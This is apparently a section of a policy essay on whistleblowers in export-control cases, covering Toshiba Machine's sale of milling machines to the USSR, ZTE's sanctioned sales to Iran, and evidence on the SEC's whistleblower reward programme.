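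CoCom banned selling the Soviet bloc milling machines with more than two axes. A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool, and each axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn the tool or the workpiece. Two axes are enough for simple shapes, but a propeller blade twists and changes thickness along its length, so cutting one accurately requires several axes moving together under computer control.

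Navies care about this because a badly shaped propeller is loud. The blades change the pressure of the water around them, which makes a noise called cavitation, and they produce distinct tones as they cut through the wake of the submarine's hull. According to Wrubel, the Soviet Union learned from John Walker, who sold it US Navy secrets, how well the Americans could track these sounds, and then looked for Western machines that could make quieter propellers.

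Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four MBP-110 milling machines for about $17 million. Each had nine axes, stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape propellers 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled the cutters, along with software for designing propellers. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold four smaller five-axis machines for another $10.7 million.

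The Soviet buyer had first approached Wako Koeki, a trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine. To get an export licence, Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that the large machines had two axes and would go to a civilian power utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for a less capable machine. The four large machines left Japan between December 1982 and June 1983, and technicians at a Leningrad shipyard then restored the capabilities that had been left off the licence forms.

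Many people must have known. Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to the Soviet Union over eighteen months to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. In *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the Tokyo District Court found that executives had suppressed objections within the company, and that one of the two convicted managers had himself disliked the plan before going along with his boss. Nobody at Toshiba Machine is known to have reported the sales. The one person who did was a former employee of the trading firm.

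### Kumagai's letter

Kumagai had worked for Wako Koeki in Moscow for years and had taken part in the deal. According to the judgment, software for the machines reached the firm's Moscow office through him in July 1984. He left the company in 1985 and wrote to CoCom that December, reportedly enclosing his own address and documents about the machines.

His motive is disputed. Japanese officials claimed that he first threatened to reveal the sales unless someone paid him to stay silent, and that he wrote the letter when nobody did. The judgment does not mention such a demand. According to the court, the people most likely to know about one were destroying documents and preparing a false report to the ministry, so their word is worth little. But even if the story is true, the letter was accurate. Rotblat's proposal to investigate each informant's good faith could have led officials to discard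 one of the best tips in the history of export controls.

The ministry asked the company about the sales and accepted its denial. In March 1986, the ministry reported that it had no clear grounds for suspecting illegal exports, according to a chronology by the Japanese company Timewell.

The ministry was poorly placed to judge this tip because it had approved the exports itself, so confirming Kumagai's story meant admitting that it had failed to check them. Its licensing officials normally assumed that application forms were true, and according to Wrubel it had just 34 people inspecting exports. The National Academies write that specialised offices handled strategic trade mostly out of public view, and that companies relied partly on established understandings with them. One Japanese newspaper later reported that a ministry official had written Toshiba Machine a memo on how to get round CoCom's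 rules.

Accounts differ on where Kumagai sent the letter. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* reports that he wrote to the ministry, whereas the court named CoCom. Both may be partly right, since CoCom had to rely on the Japanese government to investigate. Kumagai reportedly also approached the Tokyo police, without success.

### How the case reopened

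American officials began pressing Japan a few months after the letter. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's account for the agency's in-house journal, the United States presented its first intelligence on the machine tools in early to mid-1986, and Japan denied the allegations. That December Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, brought better intelligence, but the Japanese government rejected it, relying on information from Toshiba. At a CoCom meeting in January 1987, the Americans told the other members that they had evidence against both Toshiba and Kongsberg.

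Norway then opened a serious investigation and admitted that violations had taken place. This probably mattered a great deal, because Toshiba Machine's managers could burn their own files, but the deal had left another set of papers with a company in Norway. The Norwegian record was also incomplete. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that officials at the Norwegian trade ministry had destroyed numerous critical documents about the sales.

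Japan again denied everything. The Washington Times published the story on 20 March 1987, Congress took an interest, and MITI opened a second inquiry. Toshiba Machine responded with more false statements, stamped with its president's seal. Its deception worked until the police took over. They obtained confessions after seizing company documents and employees' diaries at the end of April and questioning one employee for 22 days.

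It is unclear how much of this Kumagai caused. Japanese officials said the United States had learned of the sales from his letter, while Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. The released text of *The Toshiba Case* never mentions Kumagai, but the CIA blacked out several passages, and an agency protecting an informant would probably leave him out. The dates fit the Japanese version fairly well. The first American approach came within months of the letter, and Kumagai reportedly visited the US embassy in Tokyo by the summer of 1986, before Iklé returned with fuller intelligence. But the Americans could have had other sources for both the first approach and the later intelligence.

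A second allegation shows how hard it was to make a case on intelligence alone. In August 1987 the CIA told officials that it had strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation, Toshiba Machine's parent company, had been passing microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan denied wrongdoing. US officials argued over the evidence for months, and one of them said that Colin Powell had left a briefing unconvinced. The analyst complained that officials kept confusing an intelligence case with a legal one. The published accounts mention no insider and no cooperative foreign police force, and nobody confessed. The parent company also had far more to lose than its subsidiary, so the two cases are not directly comparable.

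### Penalties and the three-year limit

Japanese law gave prosecutors three years to bring charges over an illegal export. For the large machines, the deadlines fell between December 1985 and June 1986. Kumagai's letter arrived just as the first deadline was passing. When the ministry dismissed the tip in March 1986, prosecutors still had about three months to charge the company over the last machine. The police did not act until 1987, well after that final deadline.

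The smaller machines followed in the spring of 1984, so the time limit for prosecuting those exports expired at about the time of the first police searches. Prosecutors could still bring charges over later shipments connected to the first sale. The Soviet customer had complained about how the large machines performed, and in June and July 1984 Toshiba Machine had sent twelve replacement cutter heads and some corrected software, both without permission. The cutter heads left Yokohama on 20 June 1984, and prosecutors indicted the company on 15 June 1987, five days before the time limit for that shipment expired.

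On 22 March 1988 the court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen (then about $15,700), less than 0.1% of the price of the four large machines. The court also gave the two managers suspended sentences of ten months and one year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

The consequences outside court were more severe. In May 1987 MITI barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London estimates that the ban cost the company more than $100 million in lost business. The chairman and president of Toshiba Corporation resigned, and in August 1988 the US Congress passed trade sanctions against the companies involved. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading arm and brought criminal charges against its manager.

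Japan also lengthened its time limit from three years to five, and Norway proposed to lengthen its own from two years to ten. Short limits are particularly bad for whistleblowing because insiders often wait to report until they have left the company. Kumagai may have felt he was acting promptly when he wrote, roughly three years after the first shipment.

### Did the machines make submarines quieter?

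A Pentagon official estimated that the sale had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and would force the United States to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on new ways of finding submarines. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO had once been able to hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and could now hear them from only 10. King's College London found claims of between $1 billion and $100 billion in damage to the US Navy, a range so wide that presumably nobody had measured the damage.

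The timing casts doubt on the strongest claims. The shipyard had only two of the large machines installed by December 1983, and US officials contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. Officials first blamed the larger, nine-axis machines, but later thought the Soviet Union had used those for aircraft carriers and the five-axis machines for submarines.

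Toshiba Machine was probably not the only supplier. Its employees said they had seen a French-built machine in the same Leningrad factory cutting a very twisted propeller of the kind suited to quiet submarines. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but Norwegian police also came to suspect a French firm. Some of the Americans who stressed the damage also had an interest in doing so. According to the CIA analyst, many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for sharply higher spending on submarines.

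The Tokyo court noted that nobody had proved any harm to international peace and security. The charges concerned unlicensed parts and software, so prosecutors did not need to prove anything about submarines. *International Law*, a commentary in a Waseda University law bulletin, reports that the defence may have avoided argument for fear of angering the United States. The commentary still takes the court's remark to mean that the judges were unwilling to accept the American view, but that interpretation reads too much into it. The machines probably helped the shipyard make better propellers, but how much quieter they made any submarine is still unknown.

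### How ZTE sold American equipment to Iran

In 2010 ZTE began bidding for two contracts to build phone networks in Iran, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Both needed American components that US law forbade anyone to send there without a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million* describes how ZTE proceeded.

ZTE took control of a small firm called Beijing 8 Star and made it a party to the contracts. On paper, 8 Star would buy the American parts and ZTE would supply only its own equipment. ZTE called 8 Star an "isolation company". But 8 Star had no trading history or business reputation, and in the end ZTE bought and shipped the parts itself. Its staff packed them in containers among ZTE's own products and left them off the customs declarations.

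They did, however, include them on the packing lists inside the containers, presumably because the customer had to know what was in the boxes. Even a smuggler who lies to customs has to give an accurate list to the people who install the equipment, and someone may pass that list to a journalist.

On 22 March 2012, Reuters reported that ZTE had sold Iran's largest telecoms company a system for monitoring phone and internet traffic. Reuters had a 907-page packing list, dated July 2011, that included products from Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Oracle, Cisco and Dell, according to Stabroek News' *FBI probes China's ZTE over Iran tech deals* (2012). If an employee of ZTE or its customer leaked the list, then an unknown insider did more than Yablon to expose the scheme. But an intelligence service or a competitor could equally have supplied the list.

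### What Yablon added

Yablon had joined ZTE's American subsidiary in 2011 as its general counsel, or chief lawyer. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017) traces the investigation to media reports in 2012. Yablon spoke to the FBI on 2 May that year, about six weeks after the Reuters story. The Wire China's *Fall Guy* (2022) also reports that he went to the FBI after the government had started to investigate. The Columbian's *ZTE whistleblower speaks out* calls him the employee who triggered the investigation, but the dates don't support that.

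He could describe the company's reaction. He told two FBI agents that ZTE officials had talked about shredding documents and altering the records of what they had shipped, and he let the agents copy the files on his work laptop. The FBI wrote up his account in a 32-page affidavit and opened a criminal investigation into the suspected cover-up, according to The Register's *FBI investigates ZTE cover-up allegations* (2012). Police usually write such affidavits to request a search warrant, so his statement may have helped investigators gain access to ZTE's files.

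In July 2012 the website The Smoking Gun published extracts from the affidavit, which named Yablon. He had believed the affidavit would stay sealed.

The leak badly harmed Yablon and quite possibly the investigation. That summer ZTE had the employees involved in the Iranian sales sign non-disclosure agreements. It told Yablon that no company computer was available, so he did his job on paper until he left in April 2015. ZTE had paused new shipments of American goods after the Reuters report, but at a meeting in November 2013 chaired by the then chief executive, senior managers planned to resume them. ZTE shipped more American equipment to Iran from 2014 until January 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Factual Resume* describes the new front company as a large manufacturer whose parent was listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. That made it a far more believable exporter than 8 Star.

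The FBI's known informant was still on ZTE's payroll for more than a year of this second round of sales to Iran, but he could hardly have found out about it, because he had no computer and his employer knew he had talked. ZTE's outside lawyers did not find out either. They told the Justice Department several times that the sales had stopped, because ZTE had told them so.

### The internal documents and the plea

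The strongest evidence came from ZTE's own files. On 7 March 2016 the US Commerce Department put ZTE on its Entity List, which meant that anyone sending the company controlled American goods needed a licence. The department relied mainly on two internal ZTE documents. One showed that ZTE had re-exported controlled goods to countries under US sanctions, and the other explained how to set up a series of shell companies to hide such sales from the US government.

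Commerce's announcement of the penalty did not explain how officials had obtained these documents. Reuters later reported, in *Long before Trump's trade war, Huawei's activities were secretly tracked* (ABS-CBN), that US officials had been collecting data from telecoms executives as they passed through American airports. The documents could have come from that effort or from Yablon's laptop. The official announcements give Yablon no credit for the outcome, but he deserves a lot if the documents came from his laptop.

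Documents from one company can also expose practices at another where no insider has come forward. The ZTE documents described how a rival, referred to as F7, used "cut-off companies" to do business in countries under embargo. Fortune (2016) relayed evidence from the New York Times that F7 was Huawei, including that F7's failed bid for an American company matched one of Huawei's.

Meanwhile ZTE was trying to hide the second round of sales from a forensic accounting firm that its lawyers had hired. Between January and March 2016 a team of about 13 people removed the transactions from the company's databases, and an automatic function deleted the team's emails every night. Each member agreed in writing to pay ZTE 1 million yuan, about $150,000, for any disclosure. Yablon's evidence dated from 2012 and could not have covered any of this. ZTE eventually told its lawyers what it had done, and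 they reported it to the government with the company's permission.

Investigators also did a good deal of ordinary work, involving search warrants, numerous interviews and hundreds of thousands of documents, according to ICE's *ZTE Corporation pleads guilty in Dallas*. On 7 March 2017, exactly a year after the trade restrictions, ZTE agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break sanctions law, obstructing justice and making a false statement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, the charging document, ZTE obstructed justice by hiding the sales made between 2013 and 2016. The charge did not include the cover-up that Yablon had described in 2012.

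The total penalty was about $1.19 billion:

- $661 million to the Commerce Department, which suspended $300 million of it on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement
- $430 million in criminal fines and forfeiture
- $101 million to the Treasury

ZTE therefore had to pay about $892 million at once, some 28 times the value of the American goods it had sent to Iran. At the time, it was the largest penalty the US government had imposed in an export-control case. The Entity List probably did much to make ZTE settle, because ZTE's products depended on American parts. Officials would have less leverage over a small broker who can close one shell company and open another.

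### What the two men lost

Yablon says he received death threats from phone numbers registered to ZTE. The FBI offered him and his wife witness protection, which they turned down, and after the leak they went into hiding. For several years no other company would hire him. Commerce had addressed its subpoena to him as general counsel, so he was under pressure from the government as well, and ZTE refused to pay for a lawyer. He hired at least five, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, used up his savings and borrowed from family and friends. He sued ZTE over the legal costs and settled on confidential terms. In 2015 he found work as general counsel of a marketing agency in Dallas, and he now runs a small practice. Most of this is his own account, which he gave while promoting a book.

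He received no award. He has said that he did not qualify for the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme because he had gone to the FBI instead, and his lawyer has said that a claim would have required him to reveal a client's confidences, against state ethics rules. In-house lawyers at a chip maker or server builder are among the people most likely to understand an export violation, but confidentiality rules could similarly limit what they can do with information they learn through their jobs.

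Less is known about what Kumagai lost. He had already quit his job when he wrote to CoCom, and he reportedly feared KGB retaliation. He published a book about the affair in 1988 and later became a prize-winning mystery novelist. No account of the case mentions a reward.

### From tip to penalty

| | Toshiba Machine | ZTE |
|---|---|---|
| Insider's report | December 1985 | May 2012 |
| First penalty | Export ban, May 1987 (17 months) | Trade restrictions, March 2016 (46 months) |
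| Criminal outcome | Conviction, March 1988 (27 months) | Plea agreement, March 2017 (58 months) |
| Evidence that supported the insider | US intelligence, Norway's investigation, employees' confessions | A packing list, internal documents, searches, the company's own admission |
| The goods at the time of the report | All eight machines already shipped | Some already in Iran, with more to follow from 2014 |
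| Reward | None known | None |

The delays had different causes. In Japan, the officials who received the tip did not want it to be true. If they had sent in the police in January 1986, they might have obtained the same confessions more than a year earlier and could still have prosecuted the sale of at least one large machine. American officials took Yablon seriously from the start, but spent years dealing with a company that lied to its own lawyers. A reward might have brought either man forward sooner, but it would not have shortened these delays.

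Resolving a case quickly matters more for chips than it did for milling machines, which last for decades. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022 and announced its successor in 2024. By the end of a case as long as ZTE's, the smuggled chips would be two generations out of date, and their owner would already have used them through their most valuable years.

The Soviet deal would have been easiest to stop before delivery. Toshiba Machine signed the contract in April 1981 and shipped the first machine 20 months later. A single letter during that time could have kept the machines in Japan, if anyone had believed it.

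Late reports still have some value, because complicated equipment needs support, which can be cut off. The Soviet shipyard needed new cutter heads and corrected software within about a year of delivery. It also had a five-year service agreement with Kongsberg, but Norway cut off Kongsberg's support in 1987. Smuggled servers also break down and need spare parts, though a capable owner can do most repairs without the manufacturer.

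Both cases are famous because they ended in scandal and heavy penalties, so they are likely to make whistleblowing look more effective than it is. Without American pressure, Kumagai's letter might have stayed in a ministry file as a complaint that officials had checked and found groundless.

The Norwegian investigation gives a rough idea of how much insiders failed to report. Besides Toshiba Machine, the police suspected six manufacturers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain of breaking CoCom's rules by re-exporting milling equipment. Of the countries they asked for help, only West Germany cooperated. These were suspicions, not convictions. If the police were right, at least seven companies had made such sales, but the published accounts name an informant at only one of the firms involved, the trading company that had brokered the Japanese deal.

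## The US securities programme: the best-measured case of paying for tips

Neither Kumagai nor Yablon is known to have received money for reporting an illegal export. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has awarded whistleblowers more than $2.4 billion under a programme that Congress created in 2010. The Senate bill on export violations copies that programme. Economists have also studied whistleblowing about corporate fraud for longer, and with better data, than whistleblowing about secret weapons or smuggling. They have fairly good evidence that rewards bring in more useful reports. It is much harder to tell how many frauds go unreported, and the SEC's annual figures don't help.

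### How the programme works

The programme followed a failure to act on good tips. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival investment firm, began warning the SEC in 2000 that Bernard Madoff's reported profits were impossible. SEC staff looked into Madoff and found no fraud. His scheme, which paid earlier investors with later investors' money, collapsed in December 2008, when he confessed to his sons. Markopolos was an outsider, so he was not strictly a whistleblower. Like Kumagai's letter, his warnings failed because officials did not believe them.

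The SEC already had a small reward scheme at the time, limited to insider trading. The agency's inspector general found in *Assessment of the SEC's Bounty Program* (2010) that the scheme had paid $159,537 to five people in about twenty years. In July 2010 Congress replaced the scheme through the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis.

Anyone can now report a violation of securities law and claim an award, whatever their nationality and wherever they live. They don't have to work for the company. Someone who spots a fraud by analysing public documents can qualify, as Markopolos might have done. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

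- The person must come forward voluntarily, before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the matter.
- The information must be original, meaning that it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis.
- It must lead to a successful SEC case with penalties and repayments of more than $1 million.

The award is then 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects. Unlike the Allied Commission's rewards in Germany, it has no fixed cap, so exposing a bigger fraud pays more. Awards come from a fund that the SEC fills with penalties from violators, so Congress does not have to budget for them each year.

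The SEC sets each award between 10% and 30% based on how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped afterwards. It may pay more for exposing a violation that took place partly abroad, because its staff would struggle to gather the evidence themselves. It may pay less to someone who took part in the fraud or waited too long to report it. If a 30% award would be $5 million or less, the SEC pays 30% unless it has a reason to pay less.

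Some of the best-informed people face extra restrictions. The rules generally exclude lawyers who learned of a fraud from a client. Directors, compliance officers and internal auditors usually have to raise the problem inside the company and wait 120 days before they can claim. There are exceptions, for example when investors are about to suffer serious harm. As ZTE's lawyer, Yablon would probably have had no claim even if the company's offence had been securities fraud.

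A whistleblower can report anonymously through a lawyer but must tell the SEC who they are before it pays an award. The SEC keeps their identity confidential as far as the law allows, and it publishes award decisions without naming the recipient or, usually, the company. Most whistleblowers' lawyers work for a share of the award, so they have a reason to turn away weak cases.

Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for their job back, double their lost pay and their legal costs. In 2018 the US Supreme Court limited this protection to people who had reported to the SEC. The man who brought the case had complained only internally before Digital Realty Trust dismissed him. Employees who tell only a manager therefore have less protection. Another rule bars companies from using contracts to stop people from talking to the SEC. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower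 Program* counts 11 SEC cases under this rule in fiscal 2024, a record. ZTE's non-disclosure agreements are an extreme version of what the rule forbids.

Foreign employees can collect large awards under the American programme, but its protection against retaliation is much weaker abroad. Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer for Siemens in China, said the company had fired him for objecting to corrupt payments. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York rejected his suit because the Dodd-Frank protections against retaliation did not apply outside the United States. A month later the SEC awarded more than $30 million to another whistleblower who lived abroad.

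### Tips and awards

In fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) puts the number of tips at about 26,000. That is about 2.5 award recipients for every thousand tips.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips from two prolific people | People awarded | Total awarded | Awards per 1,000 tips | Same, without those two people |
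|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | 68 | nearly $600 million | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | 47 | over $255 million | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | 48 | over $60 million | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | – | 65 | over $158 million | 2.5 | – |

The dollar totals vary widely from year to year because a few awards dominate them. The SEC (2023) reported that one person received almost $279 million in fiscal 2023, nearly half of that year's total. By the end of fiscal 2024, the agency had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to the National Law Review. Adding the next two years brings the number of recipients to 557, though the SEC counts a person twice if they receive awards under two separate orders.

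The SEC used to publish the number of tips from each foreign country. Law360's *A Look At SEC CFTCs Record Year For Whistleblower Awards* (2024) gives a total of 5,044 up to fiscal 2021, about a tenth of all tips to that point. Since then the agency has named only the countries that send the most, which in fiscal 2025 were Canada, Britain, Italy, Germany and China. So some people in China are willing to report to an American agency, but most of them may be investors complaining about a stock or a cryptocurrency, which is far less dangerous than revealing something the Chinese government wants to hide.

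### Why 2.5 per thousand is not a success rate

The two people in the third column sent roughly 33,000 tips in three years, nearly half of everything the SEC received. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) noticed that without them, tips did not grow between 2022 and 2024. If they sent as many tips in 2026 as in 2025, leaving them out raises the 2026 ratio from 2.5 to 4.6. Because two people can change the ratio this much, it is a poor measure of how reliable the other senders are.

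Awards also come years after tips, because the SEC must first investigate, win or settle the case, invite claims and decide who deserves what. Dividing one year's awards by the same year's tips therefore understates how often tips lead to awards when the number of tips is growing. The delay varies from case to case, but as an illustration, if the people who won awards in 2026 had typically sent their tips around 2019, when about 5,200 arrived, the rate would be 12 awards per thousand tips.

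Many useful tips earn nothing. A case that ends in a $900,000 penalty, for example, falls below the threshold for an award. In one case from fiscal 2025, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and saved staff considerable time. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing because it had collected no money from the violator. The ratio also leaves out anyone who never applied.

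Most tips probably don't come from insiders. In fiscal 2025, tipsters classified 28% of their tips as market manipulation and 27% as fraudulent investment offers, both of which victims and other traders can often see. Only 11% concerned companies' disclosures and accounts, where an employee's knowledge matters most.

The share of claims that succeed is a little more informative. In fiscal 2025 the SEC gave awards to 48 people and turned down 275, so about one claimant in seven received an award. Rejected claimants include people who had sent nothing relevant and people whose good information never reached the investigators. Even a perfect count of useful tips would leave out the frauds that nobody reported.

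### Noise and delay

Critics of reward schemes say that money attracts so many poor tips that officials miss the good ones. The 33,000 tips from two people look like strong support for this, although nobody has shown that the two wrote for the money. Those tips are also much quicker to sort than thousands of plausible messages from different people, because staff can quickly set aside one person's thousandth message. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers see artificial intelligence causing a surge of tips. The SEC's total did not rise in 2026, so any surge was either small or offset by a fall in other tips.

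The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. The rule doesn't affect people who send large numbers of tips but never claim an award. The same number of tips would be a far greater burden on an agency with a much smaller staff, such as BIS.

Another complaint is that awards are slow. The SEC told Senator Chuck Grassley that much of its whistleblower office's work is assessing claims, and that rejecting weak ones takes time that could go to strong ones. Advocates also worry about refusals. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the agency had turned down all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025. But the federal government was shut down for almost half of that quarter, and the fiscal year still ended with more award recipients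 than either of the previous two. Smoak nevertheless thinks the agency has become stingier.

Falling enforcement may reduce awards more than any change in attitude, because awards are a percentage of penalties and shrink when the SEC brings fewer or smaller cases. According to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*, the SEC brought 784 cases in fiscal 2023 and 348 in fiscal 2026. It obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026). Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and the SEC collected the full amount, awards at the top rate would total about $330 million, little more than the largest single award of 2023.

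### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best-known study of the subject covers a period before the programme existed. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) collected 216 cases of alleged fraud between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed the ones that looked frivolous, and read press reports and court papers to work out who had first exposed each fraud.

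No single group dominated in exposing the frauds. Excluding those that companies disclosed themselves, employees exposed about 17%, journalists 13% and industry regulators 13%. The SEC, whose job is to find securities fraud, exposed only about 7%. Employees usually knew more about the fraud than the other groups did, but they also suffered more for exposing it. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing important responsibilities.

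The economists then found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The US government pays a large share of American medical bills, so an employee who exposes fraud at a hospital or drug company can often bring a qui tam suit.

This is the most quoted evidence for paying whistleblowers, and it points in the expected direction, but it rests on few cases. If employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, 14% elsewhere and 17% overall, then health care made up only about a ninth of the sample, perhaps one or two dozen frauds. Some of the gap also probably comes from how visible the frauds were rather than from rewards. False billing passes through the hands of many clerks and nurses, while a false entry in a bank's accounts may be known to three people in the finance department.

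The same study tested the critics' concern that rewards encourage false accusations. If the prospect of money led many people to invent claims, a larger share of the suits against health-care companies should have turned out to be baseless. The study found no sign of this. The result is reassuring about false accusations that reach court, but it doesn't cover false tips that waste a month of an investigator's time and are then dropped.

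### What changes when an insider talks

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call and colleagues, 2018) matched US enforcement cases over false company accounts, going back to the late 1970s, with government records of employees' allegations. Cases with a whistleblower ended with larger penalties than those without one, by roughly $90 million for the company and more than $50 million for the employees responsible. Prison sentences for guilty executives were about two years longer, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

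The researchers controlled for company size and many features of the fraud, but they could not run an experiment. People may be more willing to risk their careers over a serious fraud, which would have drawn a heavier penalty anyway. The result on speed is harder to explain this way, since large frauds are usually complicated and slow to investigate. That result also fits what the SEC says it pays for: documents, names of witnesses and an explanation of who did what.

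A whistleblower can also affect what a company does next. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017) studied roughly 300 companies whose employees had complained to the US Labor Department of retaliation for reporting financial wrongdoing. Afterwards, these companies showed fewer signs of false accounting and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies that had faced no such complaint.

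Part of this improvement might have happened anyway. If people complain when misconduct is at its worst, the following years will tend to look better even if nobody acts on the complaint. Wilde's comparison with similar companies reduces this problem but does not remove it. His study also covers companies where someone had already complained, so it provides little evidence about whether the possibility of a whistleblower deters misconduct at other companies.

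*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies that already faced paid whistleblowers before 2010 with companies that did not. The first group had state pension funds as shareholders, in states that let whistleblowers sue over fraud against the state, which could include fraud on those funds. The new programme changed less for these companies. Accounting fraud at the other companies fell by 12% to 22% relative to them. The estimate depends on how well anyone can measure fraud that may still be hidden. If it is roughly right, much of the programme's value comes from preventing fraud, which a count of tips does not measure.

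### How people respond to money and to risk

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested the effect of cash more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. They studied about 5,000 qui tam suits, using differences in how generously courts treated whistleblowers. Where the expected reward was larger, people filed more suits, the Justice Department spent longer investigating them, and a larger share ended in a settlement.

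The share of suits that settled rose as the number of suits grew, whereas it should have fallen if higher rewards had mainly attracted opportunists. Longer investigations could mean that weak cases took more time to dismiss, but together with the settlements they suggest that officials found more worth pursuing. However, a qui tam suit takes a lawyer and months of work, so people with nothing to offer mostly stay away. Filling in a web form is much easier, so the study can't show that rewards would raise the quality of tips sent that way.

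People also report more when losing their job would hurt them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that employees filed more complaints about unsafe workplaces when American states increased unemployment benefits, even though nobody had offered them a reward or changed the law on whistleblowing. Apparently, many people stay silent because they can't afford to be fired, and an award that might arrive in six years doesn't help them cover their bills in the meantime.

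Small rewards may even discourage reporting. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, described wrongdoing at work to more than 2,000 American employees and asked what they would do under different laws. When people found the offence morally outrageous, a low reward could make them less willing to report than no reward at all, probably because it turned a duty into a badly paid job. Large rewards did not have this drawback. These were questionnaire answers, like those in Melman's poll, and should be treated with the same caution. They do suggest that a token payment is a poor compromise between paying well and not paying.

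Companies complain that rewards persuade employees to skip the internal hotline and go straight to the government. According to the SEC's annual report for fiscal 2017, about 62% of award recipients were current or former employees of the company, and about 83% of those had first raised the matter internally or knew that a supervisor was already aware of it. The SEC encourages internal reporting. Someone who reports internally and then goes to the agency within 120 days keeps the date of the internal report, and may get a higher award percentage. In fiscal 2025 the agency did not reduce any awards because a whistleblower had interfered with a company's internal reporting system.

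The 83% covers only people who succeeded, and those who went straight to the SEC may have failed more often. But the figure makes it unlikely that large numbers of successful whistleblowers are bypassing their employers for the money. The Supreme Court's 2018 decision gives them a better reason than money to go straight to the SEC, because an employee who speaks only to a manager now has no protection under Dodd-Frank. If a company is smuggling on purpose, an internal report does more harm than good, since it warns the people who would destroy the evidence.

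### The British regulators' doubts

British regulators studied the American programmes and advised against copying them. In a July 2014 note to Parliament, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority said they had found no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They argued that rewards would benefit only the few people whose information led to large fines, and would be complex and costly to administer. They also feared that rewards would undermine internal reporting, encourage malicious or opportunistic claims, and damage witnesses' credibility in court.

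Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) answered these points in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards*. The claim about missing evidence was wrong when the regulators made it, because the comparison between health care and other industries had been published four years earlier. Later studies by Wilde and by Call and colleagues added to the evidence. On false claims, Nyreröd and Spagnolo pointed out that American programmes pay only after the government has won, and that people who lie to the authorities risk prosecution. They also argued that the money recovered far exceeds the cost of running the programmes.

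The regulators' case was stronger on the SEC. By the summer of 2014 it had made only a handful of awards, too few for anyone to measure their effect. That was a reason to wait for more evidence rather than to conclude firmly that rewards don't work. The regulators were also right that few people receive awards, but this does little to weaken the case for rewards, because even a small chance of several million dollars can persuade someone to call a lawyer.

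Nyreröd and Spagnolo are less convincing on court testimony. A defence lawyer will tell the jury that the main witness stands to gain millions. This matters more if the case depends on who said what in a meeting than if the witness has brought documents, which can be checked against other records. A percentage reward can also tempt an employee to let a fraud grow before reporting it. The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal 2025 for unreasonable delay. It explained that late reports leave investors exposed, make evidence harder to obtain and may run into time limits, as Kumagai's did.

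British opinion has since shifted. Whistleblower Network News cites a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, which found that rewards encourage people to come forward. In November 2025 the British tax authority launched a scheme that pays informants 15% to 30% of the extra tax collected in large cases, close to the American terms.

### How much fraud nobody finds

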